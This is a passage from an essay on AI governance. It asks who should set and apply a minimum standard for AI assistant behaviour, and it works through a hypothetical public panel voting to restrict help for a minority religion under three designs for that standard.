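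People who apply Rawls's theory to AI face a version of the same question. His principles of justice govern a society's main institutions, which he called its basic structure. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* reports that scholars disagree about whether private companies belong to it. Some include only institutions that can use legal force, which would leave out an AI developer. In a 2022 essay, Gabriel concentrates on how institutions use AI. He argues that AI systems operating within the basic structure must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off. This seems right for a system that decides who gets a welfare payment, but it is harder to say whether it covers a general assistant that people use for recipes one day and benefit claims the next.

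### Who sets a floor, and who applies it

Developers already set minimum standards of a kind. According to Kolt and colleagues, OpenAI's Model Spec requires its systems to comply with applicable laws and ranks its rules in a "chain of command". Anthropic's 2023 constitution included some principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and others based on Apple's terms of service. Anthropic dropped this material from its 2026 revision, which tries to give better guidance on conflicts between values.

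The developer knows its systems best and can correct a mistake quickly, but it also has money at stake. Kazeev and Phan expect users to abandon an assistant that scolds them for wanting a sales pitch, so they would accept a standard of integrity somewhat above that of the surrounding society but short of absolute. Under that standard, the assistant would write the pitch but wouldn't invent a satisfied customer. This may be sensible, but it lets commercial pressure influence how strictly the developer enforces the floor.

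A legislature has a better claim to set the floor, at least in a democracy. But AI systems cross borders, legislatures can get things wrong, and some governments require models to endorse particular claims. Kazeev and Phan would let a developer comply with a law that requires an omission, preferably while disclosing the omission. If a law requires a false statement, they say, the developer cannot satisfy both the law and the floor, and must either obey or leave the market.

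A court-like body could apply a floor written by someone else. Abiri discusses Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what people may post and publishes its reasons. He thinks such bodies can make decisions less arbitrary, but can justify only how a company uses its power, not why it should have that power. Waldron objects that judicial review lets a few unelected judges outvote elected representatives. His objection would have less force here, because the body would be reviewing a private company's decisions. But its members are not elected either, and a company that appoints or pays them may influence them.

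The public could also write the floor, but a floor does not limit a panel that can change it at will. Schuster and Kilov, in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025), suggest a different role for the public. They compare AI developers with public health officials and car designers, whose morally controversial decisions people generally accept. Schuster and Kilov think people have good reason to accept these decisions because elected institutions indirectly oversee the people who make them, and because those people can give reasons that others can challenge. On this model, the public spends less effort on training AI systems and has more power to complain about what the systems do. That suits people who are not users, since they can complain about a harmful result without having sat on a panel.

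Whoever sets the minimum standard, other people will do much of the work of applying it. Suppose it says that an assistant must treat all religions with equal respect, and a user asks for a sermon arguing that every other religion is false. The assistant might disrespect the other religions by writing the sermon, or the user's religion by refusing. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that general principles rarely settle such cases. He cites evidence that in a substantial share of the comparisons people make to train AI systems, the principles conflict or favour neither response. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares the annotators who make these judgments to judges, and argues that they have too much discretion and that nobody checks how they use it. A developer can therefore publish a good standard and still leave its annotators to decide what it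 means.

Razeghi adds that many of these decisions show up only in the answers a system gives once it is in use, so an auditor who checks a fixed set of sample answers can miss them. For a floor about equal treatment, Neuman suggests a more useful test that keeps the facts the same and changes only the names of the groups. An auditor could send the same thousand requests for leaflets, vary only the religion, and count the refusals. The auditor could also use invented groups, because a model may have learned to associate familiar names with particular political positions. Such a test can reveal unequal treatment, but it doesn't show whether the difference is justified. Neuman thinks language models could advise people on questions like that, but could not make a decision legitimate by recommending it.

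### The panel's vote under three designs

The hypothetical panel voted 72 to 28 that an assistant should refuse to help write material promoting a certain minority religion. The developer's response depends on whether it has a minimum standard that a vote can't override, and on who can change that standard.

*Without a floor*, the norm goes into the behaviour specification as long as the procedure was fair. Believers can ask whether the panel included any of them. If they make up 3 per cent of the population, a random panel of 100 will include three believers on average, with about a 5 per cent chance of including none (0.97^100). But the presence of three believers would hardly satisfy other believers, and a stricter voting rule would not protect so small a group.

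The developer might still decline to adopt the norm. If it declines because the norm is unfair to believers, it had a floor after all and failed to tell the panel. The 72 would then have a reasonable complaint of their own, because the developer asked them to decide something it had already decided.

*With a fixed floor*, the developer tells the panel beforehand which results it will not adopt. Whether this protects the believers depends on what the floor contains:

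| Floor | Does it block the panel's norm? |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness | Only if the norm rests on a false claim about the religion, makes the assistant deceive users or leads it to undermine the rule of law |
| Existing law | In countries where a person offering the same service could not lawfully refuse, but not in countries that ban the religion |
| Human rights | Probably, if freedom of religion binds companies as well as states |
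| Equal treatment of all religions | Yes |

The last of these floors would still let the panel deal with a real problem. Some of the 72 may have worried that the religion's leaflets hide what new members have to pay. They could propose that the assistant refuse to write recruitment material that hides such costs, whoever asks for it. That norm treats believers like everyone else, and many of the 28 might have voted for it.

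A fixed floor can also be wrong. If it protects only religions, it doesn't protect atheists, and it may not protect people whose practices the developer doesn't recognise as a religion. Nobody can correct that omission while the floor is fixed. Gabriel's warning about moral error applies to the people who write floors as much as to those who vote on panels.

*If the public can revise the floor*, a later panel could extend the protection to atheists, but it could also remove the minority religion from the protected list and then adopt the original norm. Requiring a two-thirds majority for revisions would not prevent this, since 72 votes out of 100 are enough. Requiring three quarters would, but only because the majority happened to be three votes short. A year's delay and a newly chosen panel would help if the vote was hasty, but not if most people have disliked the religion for generations.

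The two revisions could win by the same vote, so a developer that wants to allow one and forbid the other has to look at the reasons for them. It could require every revision to come with a reason that the people who lose by it could accept as equals. Religious believers could accept the extension to atheists, since it gives atheists only the protection believers already claim for themselves. The minority could not accept "most of us dislike you" as a reason for taking its protection away. This requirement would have to stay fixed, or the panel could repeal it first and then remove the protection, just as a majority free to revise basic liberty could do so before restricting worship. Everything else in the floor could remain open to change.

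Somebody still has to judge whether a reason is good enough. A panel that has just voted 72 to 28 is badly placed to judge its own reasons, and the developer may care mainly about keeping the majority as customers. A body independent of both could judge them, perhaps with the power to suspend a revision while it hears objections. Kazeev and Phan recommend publishing each version of a floor with its rationale and letting affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. Believers would then know what had changed and why. The reviewing body might also decide wrongly, but the believers could then object that nobody had given them a reason they could accept, whereas without a floor they could only ask for another vote.
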